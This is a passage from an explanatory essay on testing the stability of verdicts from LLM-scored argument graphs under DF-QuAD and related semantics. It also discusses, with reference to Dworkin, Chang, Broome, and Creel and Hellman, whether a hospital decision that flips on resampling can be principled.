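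Combining models had mixed effects on accuracy. Gorur and colleagues tested six models on questions from two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. On Good Judgment Open, with estimated roots and trees of depth 1, Llama 3 was right 75% of the time and Gemma 57%. Together they reached 76% when their scores were averaged and 78% when the maximum was used. But with neutral roots and trees of depth 2, Llama 3 was right 63% of the time and Mixtral 56%, while averaging their scores gave 43%, which is worse than guessing. Gorur and colleagues suggest that irrelevant arguments in the second layer explain some of the losses at depth 2. Giving a model news articles sometimes helped more than pairing it with another model. On Metaculus, articles raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 68% to 81% with a neutral root at depth 1.

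Averaging can also let one model determine the verdict. Suppose one model scores the supporter at 0.55 and the attacker at 0.45, while another scores them at 0.20 and 0.90. The averages are 0.375 and 0.675, so a neutral root ends in reject. With one merged argument on each side, the verdict always follows the model with the larger gap between its scores, whether or not that model is more accurate. This may explain why, when Gorur and colleagues paired Llama 3 with another model on Metaculus, the pair had exactly the accuracy of the weaker model. With a neutral root at depth 1, Llama 3 alone was right 81% of the time, but its pairs with Mixtral, Mistral and Gemma 2 were right 66%, 61% and 68% of the time.

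Merging adds another cut-off, the similarity above which two arguments are treated as one. Suppose two models write similar supporters scored at 0.70 and 0.60, and the only attacker scores 0.80. If the system merges the supporters, their average is 0.65 and DF-QuAD rejects the option. If it keeps them separate, their combined score is 0.88 and DF-QuAD accepts it. A slight rewording that moved the similarity from 0.51 to 0.49 could therefore reverse the verdict even if every base score stayed the same. Keeping all the arguments avoids this cut-off, but then the same reason counts once for every model that produces it. In MArgE, merging lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, though individual verdicts could have changed in both directions.

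Neither study measures the stability of verdicts or reports how many change when a model is added to or removed from the pool. Ng and colleagues repeated their runs but compared only overall accuracy. They also describe MArgE as more consistent than a debate between two models, where accuracy on the misconceptions ranged from 0.594 to 0.842 depending on which of Llama and Phi took which role. But they compare swapping the debaters' roles with rerunning MArgE unchanged, and a rerun is a much milder test. Gorur and colleagues report accuracy for each combination of models and leave robustness to irregular data for future work.

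## Testing a verdict before relying on it

Published studies seldom count how many verdicts change, so builders have to count them on their own cases. Only the scoring takes much computation. Once the model has scored the arguments many times, a program can recompute the verdict from the stored scores as often as needed.

### Freezing the case and the rule

Before collecting any scores, the builder settles the text of every argument, the links between them, the root's base score, the semantics, the threshold and the rule for ties. In the relapse case, these choices include S, A and C, a neutral base score for the root, DF-QuAD, and acceptance at 0.5 or more. A builder who chose the semantics or the threshold after seeing the scores could pick whichever made the verdict look most stable.

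The model must also give a base score, which is an argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are counted. Oren and Yun (2025), in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, warn that people often confuse this score with the argument's final strength when they can see the other arguments. A model could make the same mistake if the prompt includes the whole debate. Suppose the prompt for scoring S includes C, and the model returns 0.56 instead of 0.70. DF-QuAD then counts C a second time and lowers S to 0.45. Averaging would not remove this error, so the prompt should leave out the argument's attackers and supporters.

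The flip rate also needs a reference verdict, which is better computed from the average of a separate batch of scores than from a single run. With noise of 0.05 in each score, a single run of the relapse case ends in accept 29% of the time and reject 71% of the time. Two runs therefore disagree 41% of the time (2 × 0.29 × 0.71), so a builder who used a single run as the reference would report a flip rate of 41% on average.

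### Collecting scores and replaying them

Several models should each score the arguments with every one of several prompts, and each combination should be run several times. A program then applies the fixed rule to each complete set of scores and counts the verdicts that differ from the reference verdict.

Each verdict must be computed from scores produced in the same run. If C is absent and a new prompt lowers S and A by 0.12 each, to 0.58 and 0.48, the gap is still 0.10 and the verdict is still accept. A program that mixed the new score for S with the old score for A would compare 0.58 with 0.60 and record a flip, even though the verdict was accept in both runs.

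The builder should report the flip rate for each prompt separately, because the rate can depend on the wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models judged ten questions 20 times under each of two prompts meant to be equivalent. Changing the prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 model-question pairs and changed the flip rate by an average of 13.4 percentage points. One prompt also gave step-by-step instructions, so the effect may not come from wording alone.

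Some verdicts that flip when a prompt is reworded would also have flipped if the original prompt had been repeated. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore compares each model's agreement with itself across rewordings to its agreement across repeats of the same prompt. Across 25 models, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with ordered ratings and by 0.057 on the next most affected. The paper recommends reporting stability against the repeated-prompt baseline, but warns against relying on the comparison when that baseline agreement is very low.

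### Putting an interval on the flip rate

If the true flip rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper 95% limit on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 runs the limit is 4.9%, so a verdict that never flipped in 60 runs could still flip about once in 20 runs. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 runs without a flip. If some runs do flip, the builder can use the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions. For 18 flips in 60 runs, the interval is 20% to 43%.

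Five runs of each of twelve prompts provide fewer than 60 independent observations, and closer to twelve if most of the variation comes from the wording. Even if none of the twelve prompts reverses the verdict, up to 22% of similar wordings might. That limit assumes that the twelve are a random sample of reasonable wordings.

### Finding the smallest change that reverses the verdict

The flip rate doesn't show which score the verdict depends on. In the relapse case with C, the system rejects the option because S ends at 0.56 and A at 0.60. The table shows how much the scores must change before the system accepts the option.

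| Change | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Lower A alone | 0.040 |
| Raise S alone | 0.050 |
| Lower C alone | 0.057 |
| Lower all three scores equally | 0.047 |
| Raise S and lower A and C, all equally | 0.016 |

A matters most, since it needs the smallest change to reverse the verdict. If all three scores are equally noisy, A also accounts for 47% of the variance in the gap, compared with 30% for S and 23% for C. If C were twice as noisy as the others, it would contribute the most, so the builder should multiply each score's effect by its standard deviation. This verdict is especially fragile when the model scores in tenths, because moving any one of the three scores one step in the right direction reverses it.

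Builders can also give each score a plausible range. For graphs with attacks only, Oren and Yun use the corner points of such ranges to check whether any base scores could produce a given set of final strengths. Testing a verdict is simpler in a tree under DF-QuAD, because raising one score always moves the root's strength in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. Two calculations are enough, one with every score at the end of its range that most favours the option and one with every score at the opposite end. If each score in the relapse case could be off by 0.05, the first gives S a final strength of 0.64 against 0.55 for A, and the second gives 0.49 against 0.65. The verdict changes between the two calculations, so these ranges don't settle it.

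For larger graphs, *CE-QArg* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) provides an algorithm that searches for base scores that would give the root a desired final strength. It works out whether each argument strengthens or weakens the root, then adjusts all the scores in small steps, which are larger for arguments close to the root. The paper's example is a loan application in which the root, approval, has a neutral base score. A high salary (0.3) supports approval, but the risk of layoffs (0.7) attacks the salary argument. A poor credit score (0.6) attacks approval, and a history of late payments (0.4) supports that attack. DF-QuAD gives the root a final strength of 0.165, so the bank rejects the application.

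No change to a single score could reverse this rejection. Even if the argument about poor credit had a base score of 0, the late payments would raise its final strength to 0.40, compared with 0.09 for the argument about salary. Raising the root's base score to 1 would bring its final strength only to 0.33. This rejection is therefore much more robust to scoring errors than the one in the relapse case.

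On 100 random binary trees under quadratic energy, CE-QArg always reached the target strength, within a tolerance of 0.1, in an average of 0.01 seconds. Its score changes added up to 4.33 on average, compared with 4.04 for a slower variant. CE-QArg therefore doesn't always find the smallest changes that reverse a verdict, and the verdict may be more fragile than this total indicates. A builder who uses a neutral root also needs to hold the root's score fixed, because the algorithm otherwise changes that score the most.

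Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* that lets the user specify which scores may change and which order of final strengths to aim for. This suits systems that choose among several options. On random layered graphs under DF-QuAD, their search reached the desired order in at least 99% of cases when every score could change, but in only 24% to 87% when just the middle layers could. A failed search doesn't prove that the verdict is safe, because the search may have missed a solution. They also point out that when several paths link two arguments, raising one argument's score slightly can strengthen the other, but raising it further can weaken it. In such graphs, the builder should test a range of values for each score instead of only the lowest and highest.

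### A distribution of strengths instead of one number

Keeping the arguments fixed leaves out one source of variation, because a model may write C in some runs and not in others. In *Graduality in Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, Spaans and Doder give every argument and attack a probability of being present. Each possible combination of arguments and attacks forms an ordinary graph with its own probability, and a gradual semantics computes the final strengths in each graph. Each argument then has a distribution of strengths, from which a program can calculate the argument's expected strength, the probability that it reaches a threshold, and the probability that it is at least as strong as another argument.

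In one of their examples, argument b always has a strength of 2/3. Argument a has a strength of 1/2 if an uncertain attacker is present and 1 if it is absent. If the attacker is present with probability 2/3, both arguments have an expected strength of 2/3, but a is stronger than b only when the attacker is absent, which has probability 1/3.

Spaans and Doder use graphs with attacks only and leave base scores to future work, but the same calculation works for a QBAF with fixed scores. Suppose the model writes C in 60% of runs. The root's strength is 0.48 in those runs and 0.55 in the rest, so its expected strength is 0.508. A system that applied the threshold to the expected strength would accept the option, although most runs reject it. If the scores also have noise of 0.05, about 54% of runs accept the option, because the rejections are closer to the threshold than the acceptances and flip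 more often. Builders should decide in advance whether the verdict follows the expected strength or the more frequent outcome.

The method assumes that arguments appear independently. But a model that writes C may also tend to write similar arguments. If so, the builder can count how often each whole graph occurs and use those frequencies instead. If there are no frequencies, Thimm, Cerutti and Rienstra suggest in *Probabilistic Graded Semantics* giving every argument the same probability of being present. An argument is then robust to changes in the graph if a classical semantics usually accepts it when it is present.

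### Averaging, voting and abstaining

If the test finds instability, one remedy is to average several independent scorings. In the relapse case, averaging nine reduces the standard deviation of the gap between S's final strength and A from 0.073 to 0.024. Because the average gap is −0.04, the flip rate falls from about 29% to about 5%.

But a stricter prompt might lower every score except the root's by 0.05. S is then 0.65, A is 0.55 and C is 0.15. S ends at 0.65 × 0.85 = 0.5525, the root ends at 0.501, and the verdict becomes accept. The gap between the base scores of S and A is still 0.10, but C now lowers S by only 0.0975 instead of 0.14. Averaging more runs of the stricter prompt would not restore the original verdict, because it makes the system more likely to accept.

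The next table compares five ways of reaching a verdict under both prompts, with independent noise of 0.05 in S, A and C. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Method | Original prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One scoring | accept 29%, reject 71% | accept 51%, reject 49% |
| Average of nine scorings | accept 5%, reject 95% | accept 54%, reject 46% |
| Majority of nine verdicts | accept 9%, reject 91% | accept 53%, reject 47% |
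| One scoring, undecided if the root is within 0.05 of the threshold | accept 3%, reject 21%, undecided 77% | accept 9%, reject 8%, undecided 83% |
| Average of nine scorings, undecided if the gap is within two standard errors of 0 | accept under 0.1%, reject 36%, undecided 64% | accept 3%, reject 2%, undecided 95% |

Averaging the scores works better here than voting over the verdicts, because voting ignores how close each verdict was. But voting is less sensitive to large errors. If a program misreads one of nine scores for A as 0.06 instead of 0.60, the average falls to 0.54 and the verdict becomes accept, while only one of the nine votes changes. Taking the median of each score would also protect against this error.

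Abstaining avoids most wrong answers but leaves many cases undecided. The width of the band should depend on the noise that remains after averaging. With 36 scorings instead of nine, a band of two standard errors would be half as wide, and the system would reject the option under the original prompt about 90% of the time. However, the band allows only for variation between runs, so even a verdict this consistent can depend on the prompt, and the stricter prompt still tends to produce the opposite verdict.

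Averaging over prompts as well as runs helps if the prompts are a fair sample of reasonable wordings. Weighting the two prompts equally produces a gap of −0.018 and a verdict of reject. That result depends on which prompts the builder included, so the builder should choose them before seeing any verdicts.

When two prompts lead to different verdicts, the builder can look for the scores that caused the difference. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, compare two versions of a graph that rank the same arguments differently. A set of changes is sufficient if it would reverse the ranking without the other changes. It is a counterfactual explanation if undoing it would also restore the original ranking while the other changes remain. In the relapse case, replacing only A's score with the one from the stricter prompt reverses the verdict, and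 restoring A's old score while keeping the other new scores brings the original verdict back. Replacing only S's score or only C's is not enough. The builder should therefore first ask why confidentiality gets less weight under the stricter prompt.

### Passing the case to a person

If reasonable prompts keep producing different verdicts, that is a good reason to pass the case to a person, because more runs won't show which prompt gives confidentiality the right weight. The reviewer needs to see the arguments and the score that decides the verdict. In this case, they could be told that the system will accept the option if the request for confidentiality is scored at 0.56 or less.

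The reviewer should also see the effect of a correction before confirming it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* notes that rejecting an argument can change a result more than a modest change in its score does. Lowering C from 0.20 to 0.15 leaves the root at 0.498 and the verdict at reject, while removing C raises the root to 0.55 and reverses the verdict. A reviewer who thinks C is only slightly overrated might remove it without meaning to reverse the verdict.

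Human review takes time, and a second reviewer may decide differently. The builder also has to specify what the system does while it waits.

### How the test can mislead

A temperature of 0 can make a fragile verdict look stable. Suppose C is absent, A always scores 0.60, and S has a 55% probability of scoring 0.70 and a 45% probability of scoring 0.50. At temperature 0, all 60 of 60 runs end in accept, but at temperature 1, 45% end in reject. Even if the deployed system will run at temperature 0, the builder should also test several wordings and a higher temperature.

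A fixed abstention band is stricter under some semantics than others. Without C, the gap of 0.10 between S and A puts the root at 0.55 under DF-QuAD and at about 0.505 under quadratic energy. If the system abstains whenever the root is within 0.02 of the threshold, it needs a gap of 0.04 to accept under DF-QuAD, 0.12 under Euler-based semantics and 0.20 under quadratic energy. The feeding robot example in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* shows the same problem. With equal base scores, the fast pace wins under all three semantics, but by 0.19 under DF-QuAD and by only about 0.01 under quadratic energy. A robot that required a lead of 0.05 would act under DF-QuAD but abstain under quadratic energy. The builder should therefore apply the band to the gap between support and attack, or set it separately for each semantics.

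A verdict can also reverse when the final strength changes only slightly. Yin and colleagues test the robustness of CE-QArg's results by adding the same amount to every base score (a shared shift) and measuring how much the root's strength changes. In the relapse case, the stricter prompt changes the root's strength by only 0.021, which would look harmless on that measure even though the verdict reverses.

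A rule can also be stable because its verdicts don't depend on the reasons. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* uses a formula that converts an isolated argument's base score, from 0 to 1, into a strength between 0.50 and 0.73. If a builder combined this formula with a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept every isolated argument, even one with a base score of 0, so the flip rate for these arguments would be 0.

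To detect this, the builder should make changes that ought to alter the verdict and check that they do. Without C, the system accepts telling the family. If the notes show that the family can't prevent the harm, C might score 0.95, and DF-QuAD would lower the root to 0.22. If the patient withdraws the request for confidentiality, the builder can remove A, and the root rises to 0.78 even with C at 0.20. A system that gives the same verdict in both situations is not responding to the arguments, even if its verdicts are stable.

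### What a stability report should contain

- The frozen arguments and links, the scoring question, the semantics, the threshold, the rule for ties and the reference verdict.
- The model versions, prompts, temperature and number of runs.
- The flip rate for each model and prompt, with an interval and the share of undecided cases.
- The score that matters most, the smallest change to it that reverses the verdict, and the smallest shared shift that does so.
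- The remedy in use and the flip rate that remains, both within and between prompts.
- The changes that should have altered the verdict, and whether they did.
- What the system does with undecided cases, and who reviews them.

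## Whether a decision that flips on resampling can be principled

A stability report shows how often a verdict flips, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should act on a verdict that does. Suppose a hospital runs the assistant in the relapse case. With C at 0.20 and independent noise of 0.05 in each score, the assistant tells the family in about 29% of runs and stays silent in the other 71%. Many people would call that unprincipled, and they could have any of four requirements in mind:

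- Rule-following: the decider applies one rule to every case, without exceptions.
- Like treatment: cases that are alike in every relevant respect get the same answer.
- Faithful reasons: the reasons given for a decision are the ones that produced it.
- Endorsed reasons: the decider would stand by those reasons on reflection.

Rule-following is the easiest requirement to satisfy, because DF-QuAD is deterministic and the hospital can put every case through the same steps. But satisfying it does little to answer the complaint, since a hospital that tossed a coin for every patient would also follow a rule without exceptions.

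The pipeline as a whole does worse at treating like cases alike, since two patients with identical notes can get opposite answers. Its reasons are partly faithful, because the graph shows how the scores led to the verdict but not where the scores came from. The hospital has to endorse those reasons, and it can't endorse two different weights for the same request in the same circumstances.

### A difference that nobody can explain

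Suppose two patients with identical notes relapse on the same afternoon. The model gives S and A their usual scores both times, but scores C at 0.20 for one patient and 0.14 for the other. The hospital keeps the first patient's secret and tells the second patient's family. If the second patient complains, the hospital can point to the lower score for C, but that score doesn't correspond to any difference between the patients.

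Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, found the same problem in trained classifiers. They drew 100 different training samples from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and fitted a simple statistical model to each. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but their predictions for another were split. The second person's prediction depended on which sample the developer happened to use, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that the learning process wasn't confident enough to justify either answer.

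They measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If B₀ of B models give one answer and B₁ give the other, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With many models, self-consistency ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models of a more flexible kind on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Average error rates differed little between racial groups, so the models could look fair overall while their answers about some individuals were close to random. In the relapse case, two runs agree about 59% of the time.

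Unlike a language model that scores each case afresh, a trained classifier gives identical cases identical answers once a developer has chosen it, which hides how arbitrary the choice was. A hospital could give identical patients the same answer by storing the language model's first set of scores and reusing them, but chance would still have determined that answer.

### Dworkin's checkerboard laws

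The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offers a way to explain what is wrong with such a pattern even when people disagree about the right answer. He considers "checkerboard" laws, which settle a moral disagreement by an arbitrary division. For example, a legislature divided over abortion could forbid it to women born in even years and allow it to women born in odd years. Most people would reject this law, even though each side would get its way about half the time and opponents of a ban should prefer half a ban to a full one.

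Dworkin's explanation is that the law lacks integrity, which requires a state to act on a single coherent set of principles. To justify the ban for some women, the state must rely on a principle that it has to deny to justify the permission for others. Similarly, the hospital can defend telling one family only if preventing harm outweighs the request for confidentiality, and it can defend not telling the other only if the request outweighs preventing harm.

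The hospital might reply that both verdicts follow one principle, weighing harm against confidentiality. But nobody can reach a verdict from that principle without weights, and the weights differed between the two verdicts. The hospital might also say that nobody designed this pattern of verdicts, whereas a legislature chooses to pass a checkerboard statute. This is a reasonable excuse until the hospital measures the flip rate, but if it then keeps using the system unchanged, it has accepted the pattern.

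Dworkin's objection applies only to flips where a moral principle is at stake. He accepts arbitrary divisions in matters such as zoning, so he would have no reason to object if the assistant sometimes scheduled a routine call for the morning and sometimes for the afternoon.

Integrity also requires more than repeating earlier verdicts. According to The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts*, Dworkin wants judges to fit their decisions to earlier rulings and to justify those rulings with the principle that shows them in the best light. A system that stored its first verdict and applied it to every similar case would fit its own record, but nobody would have justified that verdict.

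### Explaining a single run

Freedman and colleagues present the argument graph as a faithful explanation because it shows what the system computes, much as the rules in a decision tree do. For a run that ends in silence, the explanation is that C weakened the argument about harm until it fell below the request for confidentiality, which is accurate for that run.

A run that ends in telling the family can be explained as accurately as one that doesn't, using the same three arguments and slightly different scores. Neither explanation includes the cause of the difference, which is that the model sampled its scores again. Each explanation accurately shows how the scores led to the decision, but a patient who asks "why did you tell my family?" wants to know why the hospital told them rather than not. A complete answer would have to include that most runs on the same notes ended in not telling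 the family.

Human deciders may not explain themselves any better. Cox (2026) gives a reason to doubt arguments for preferring human deciders on the ground that they can explain their decisions. A doctor who cites the patient's request may not know that tiredness or the previous case changed the decision. But this comparison only shows that people can have the same defect, and the explanation of a single run remains just as incomplete.

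A faithful explanation can even help someone misuse the system. Suppose a member of staff wants to tell the family and keeps rerunning the system until it returns accept. If the runs are independent, five attempts have an 82% chance of producing at least one accept (1 − 0.71⁵). The staff member can then file that run with its explanation, and the record will look the same as if the first run had ended in accept. The hospital can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and recording all of them, although with only one run the verdict would still depend on chance.

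### When neither option is better

One defence of decisions that flip on resampling is that a hospital does nothing wrong by choosing either of two permissible options. If the reasons for telling and for staying silent are balanced, no patient can complain that the hospital acted against the stronger reasons.

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) examines what balance might mean here. She discusses choices, such as one between careers in law and philosophy, in which each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but often it doesn't. Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equal.

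According to Chang, how a rational person should respond to a choice depends on how the options relate. If one is better, they should choose it, and if the two are equal, they may toss a coin. If the options can't be compared at all, any choice between them is arbitrary and falls outside rational agency. If they are on a par, a person can rationally commit to one by putting their will behind something it offers, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives them a new reason to choose it. They can also rationally drift into an option without committing, for instance by going to law school because it is the easiest path.

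Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, denies that this excuses a system that flips between options on a par. A machine that faces uncertainty, incomparable options or a vague concept may choose at random, but in a hard choice it is "never intrinsically permissible to flip a coin". "Intrinsically" here means based only on how the options relate, leaving aside considerations such as saving time.

It isn't obvious why tossing a coin should be worse than drifting. If a person may drift into either option, a coin also selects something they were allowed to choose. One possible answer is that tossing a coin treats the options as interchangeable, when they differ in ways that someone could care about and take a stand on. That is a good reason not to choose a career by coin toss. It is less clear that a hospital wrongs a patient by tossing a coin, since drifting would affect the patient in the same way.

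The more practical difficulty is that a system based on scores can't identify options that are on a par. If S and A both end with a strength of 0.60, raising S to 0.61 settles the verdict under DF-QuAD, but a small improvement needn't settle a choice between options on a par. A system that abstains when the strengths are close would leave this case undecided. But Chang (2005) argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of value can't represent parity either.

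In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that the design of agents that pursue several objectives by optimisation prevents them from identifying incommensurable options, and that even if they could, they would lack the autonomy to do more than pick one arbitrarily. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) similarly doubt that robots can make the kind of commitment Chang describes.

A flip rate near 50% is therefore poor evidence that both options are permissible, because it shows only that the average scores are close compared with the noise. A badly prompted model might favour telling a curious neighbour about the relapse in half its runs, but the hospital would still be wrong to tell them. Someone has to judge, without relying on the flip rate, whether both options are acceptable.

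### Flips as a lottery

Random choice can also be a way of being fair. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires random selection among candidates for a good that is too scarce to go to all of them. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains Broome's central principle as treating equal claims equally. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine. Giving it to neither would be perfectly fair, because both would be treated the same, but it would waste the medicine. A lottery is the second-fairest option because both patients have the same chance, though only one gets the dose.

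In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

In the relapse case, the patient has a claim to confidentiality and the family may have a claim to a warning, and the hospital can't satisfy both. If the claims were equally strong, a lottery between them might be fair. A defender could describe resampling as that lottery, because every patient with the same notes would have the same 29% chance of disclosure.

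But these odds are set by the noise in the scores, not by the strength of the claims. If the noise in each score fell from 0.05 to 0.025, the family's chance of hearing the news would fall from 29% to about 14%, and if it rose to 0.11, the chance would rise to about 40%, though nobody's claim would have changed. Equal claims call for equal chances, and on Broome's theory unequal claims call for chances in proportion to their strength. If the final strengths of S and A, 0.56 and 0.60, measured the two claims, the family's chance should be about 48%.

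The people affected also don't know that they are in a lottery. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) argues that there can be reason to prefer a deliberately constructed lottery to a "natural" one that may be biased. Resampling is a natural lottery in this sense. If a nurse's way of writing notes raises the score for confidentiality, that nurse's patients are more likely to have their information kept confidential than others with equal claims.

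Randomness need not be a fairness device. Spiekermann notes that it is sometimes an unavoidable part of a process that is beneficial overall, and that the losers can then ask for reasons. A hospital could answer that its assistant helps patients on the whole and that some noise is unavoidable. That answer is weak when averaging a few more scorings would remove most of the flips.

A useful test is whether the hospital would publish its procedure as a lottery: "If a patient like you asks for confidentiality, we will tell your family 29% of the time." If it would be embarrassed to announce those odds, it shouldn't impose them unannounced. If it considers the claims equal, it can hold an open draw with equal chances and record the result.

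### Comparing the system with people

Without the system, the decision may fall to a doctor whose judgement is also noisy. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein have collected evidence that professionals, including judges who sentence offenders, often reach very different decisions on the same case. They also describe how one person's judgements vary from one occasion to another. If the answer a family gets currently depends on which doctor is on duty, a system with a small flip rate might treat patients more equally than the staff do.

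This can justify using the system, but it doesn't make the flips principled. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein regard such noise as a flaw that organisations should reduce. A hospital has less excuse for noise in a model than in a doctor, because it can run the model on the same case fifty times with no record of its earlier answers, while a doctor would recognise the case the second time.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman go further and deny that an arbitrary decision always wrongs someone. They focus on employers and lenders. A lender whose tool turns away good borrowers acts against its own financial interest, and they think this is the most plausible meaning of the complaint that its decisions are arbitrary. But the lender has no duty to borrowers to pursue profit efficiently. An arbitrary rejection wrongs someone only if it also breaks another duty, for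 example because the lender discriminated by race or had promised to use different criteria.

Creel and Hellman argue that when an employer hires one of two equally skilled workers and rejects the other, the use of an inefficient tool doesn't in itself wrong the rejected worker, even if a better tool could have recognised both. The moral problem arises when many employers use the same tool, or tools trained on the same data, because the same person may then be unable to get a job anywhere. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend choosing at random among equally good classifiers for each decision. Different employers would then make different mistakes, and a worker rejected by one could still find a job with another.

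The first part of this argument doesn't transfer well to the relapse case. The hospital owes the patient confidentiality and needs a good enough reason to break it, so it isn't free to decide as badly as it likes, as it might be if it were pursuing a private aim. A score for C that happened to be low isn't such a reason, so the patient can complain about a breach of duty without relying on a general right against arbitrary decisions.

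The argument about repetition is more useful because it shows a drawback of removing the noise. Suppose many hospitals adopt one shared argument tree with fixed scores. Their verdicts would be stable, but if the tree gave confidentiality too little weight, all of them would breach it in similar cases. Independent noise would at least vary the mistakes, but that helps a patient less than it helps a job applicant, who can apply elsewhere. Once one hospital has told the family, another hospital's silence no longer protects the patient. Hospitals would do better to review the shared weights than to add random variation to them.

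### Three sources of flips

These positions conflict partly because they concern different kinds of flip. A system may move between two permissible options. It may be uncertain how much a reason weighs, so its scores vary around a value that more thought or information could determine. Or it may respond to morally irrelevant wording, such as whether the notes are in the first or third person.

None of the writers discusses resampled argument scores, so the table extends their views to these cases.

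| View | Both options permissible | Uncertain weight | Irrelevant wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Acceptable in matters such as scheduling, but not where the options rest on opposed moral principles | The hospital should settle on one weight and keep to it | Unacceptable, since no principle supports the difference |
| Chang | A coin is acceptable between equal options, but not between options on a par | A coin is acceptable if uncertainty leaves nothing to choose between the options | No defence, since a change of wording doesn't show that the reasons have run out |
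| Broome | A lottery is fair if people have equal claims | The odds should follow the claims, not the size of the noise | Unfair, since equal claims get unequal chances |
| Creel and Hellman | No wrong unless the decider breaks another duty | The same, but a shared error can exclude the same people everywhere | The same, with extra concern if the wording is linked to race or sex |

Flips between permissible options are the easiest to defend. If an ethics committee has decided that staff may deliver some news by phone or in person, an assistant that recommends one on Monday and the other on Tuesday does little harm. A flip between telling a patient's family and staying silent is harder to defend, even if the committee found both acceptable. Patients may decide what to tell their doctors based on which the hospital will do, so they have good reason to want to know in advance.

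When the weight of a reason is uncertain, following a random draw wastes information. Suppose that in cases like this one, the verdict from the average scores is right 70% of the time. A single run agrees with that verdict 71% of the time. If that rate is the same whether or not the verdict is right, a single run is right only 0.71 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.30, or about 58% of the time. Chang's permission to toss a coin under uncertainty applies most naturally when a person knows nothing that favours either option. In the relapse case the scores slightly favour silence, so the hospital should follow the average until it has something better.

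The average is still only the model's typical weight for confidentiality, and the hospital has to decide whether it endorses that weight.

Flips caused by irrelevant wording are the hardest to defend. They are also common, at least in older models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a dilemma from another point of view flipped about a quarter of verdicts. Under Creel and Hellman's argument, some of these flips would be excusable for a private lender, but not for a hospital that owes its patients a duty. Builders need to check that the wording is in fact irrelevant. "The patient asked for confidentiality" and "the patient begged us not to tell anyone" describe different requests, and a system that weighted them equally could miss something important.

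A builder can't tell from the flip rate which kind of flip occurred. They can detect the effects of wording by comparing prompts and rewritten notes, but if repeated runs of one prompt split, the split looks the same whether both options are permissible or the weight is uncertain. A reviewer can ask whether the hospital would defend either answer to the patient. If so, both options may be permissible. If the reviewer thinks one answer must be wrong but can't say which, the problem is uncertainty.

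### Abstaining and reporting the split

A hospital that abstains when the verdict is unstable no longer has to defend opposite answers to the same question. On reflection, it could endorse a policy in which the assistant decides only when its weighing of the reasons is clear, and a person decides the other cases. Some identical cases will still be treated differently, because the assistant will decide one and refer the other to a person, but that is easier to defend than telling one family and not the other.

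Cooper and colleagues give evidence that abstaining can also avoid mistakes. Their method withheld a prediction whenever self-consistency fell below 0.75, which, with two possible answers, means that more than about 15% of models disagreed with the majority. On a dataset about adults' incomes, individual models were wrong 17% of the time on average. The method was wrong on 8% of the cases it decided and would have been wrong on close to 40% of those it withheld, so most of the predictions it gave up were of little value.

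But in the same data, the method withheld predictions much more often for men than for women. A hospital should check whether patients in one group wait longer for an answer because the model is less consistent about them. Cooper and colleagues also point out that a process can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong, so the cases the system does decide still need review.

Handing a case to a person does not by itself make the result principled. If the hospital's reviewer decides by mood, the decision is still arbitrary, so reviewers need to give reasons and compare the case with earlier ones. While the family waits, silence is usually easier to reverse than disclosure, unless the delay allows the harm that the warning was meant to prevent.

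Reporting the split is a more modest remedy. "71 of 100 runs favoured silence" is a more faithful explanation than the account of any single run because it includes the variation between runs. But it doesn't yet give a decision, and readers may misread it as a 71% probability that silence is right, even though all 100 runs could share the same mistaken weight for confidentiality. If the hospital always follows the majority of 100 runs, identical patients will nearly always get the same answer, but the hospital will have adopted the model's typical weight without examining it.

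The split is more useful as a sign that the hospital hasn't settled how much weight to give confidentiality. An ethics committee could set that weight in advance, as it could for a shared argument tree, and publish its reasons. This resembles commitment as Chang describes it, although Chang writes about individuals' choices in their own lives. It would also answer Dworkin's objection, because one principle would govern all similar cases. The committee might still choose badly, but patients would know the policy before they confided in their doctors and could challenge the committee's reasons.
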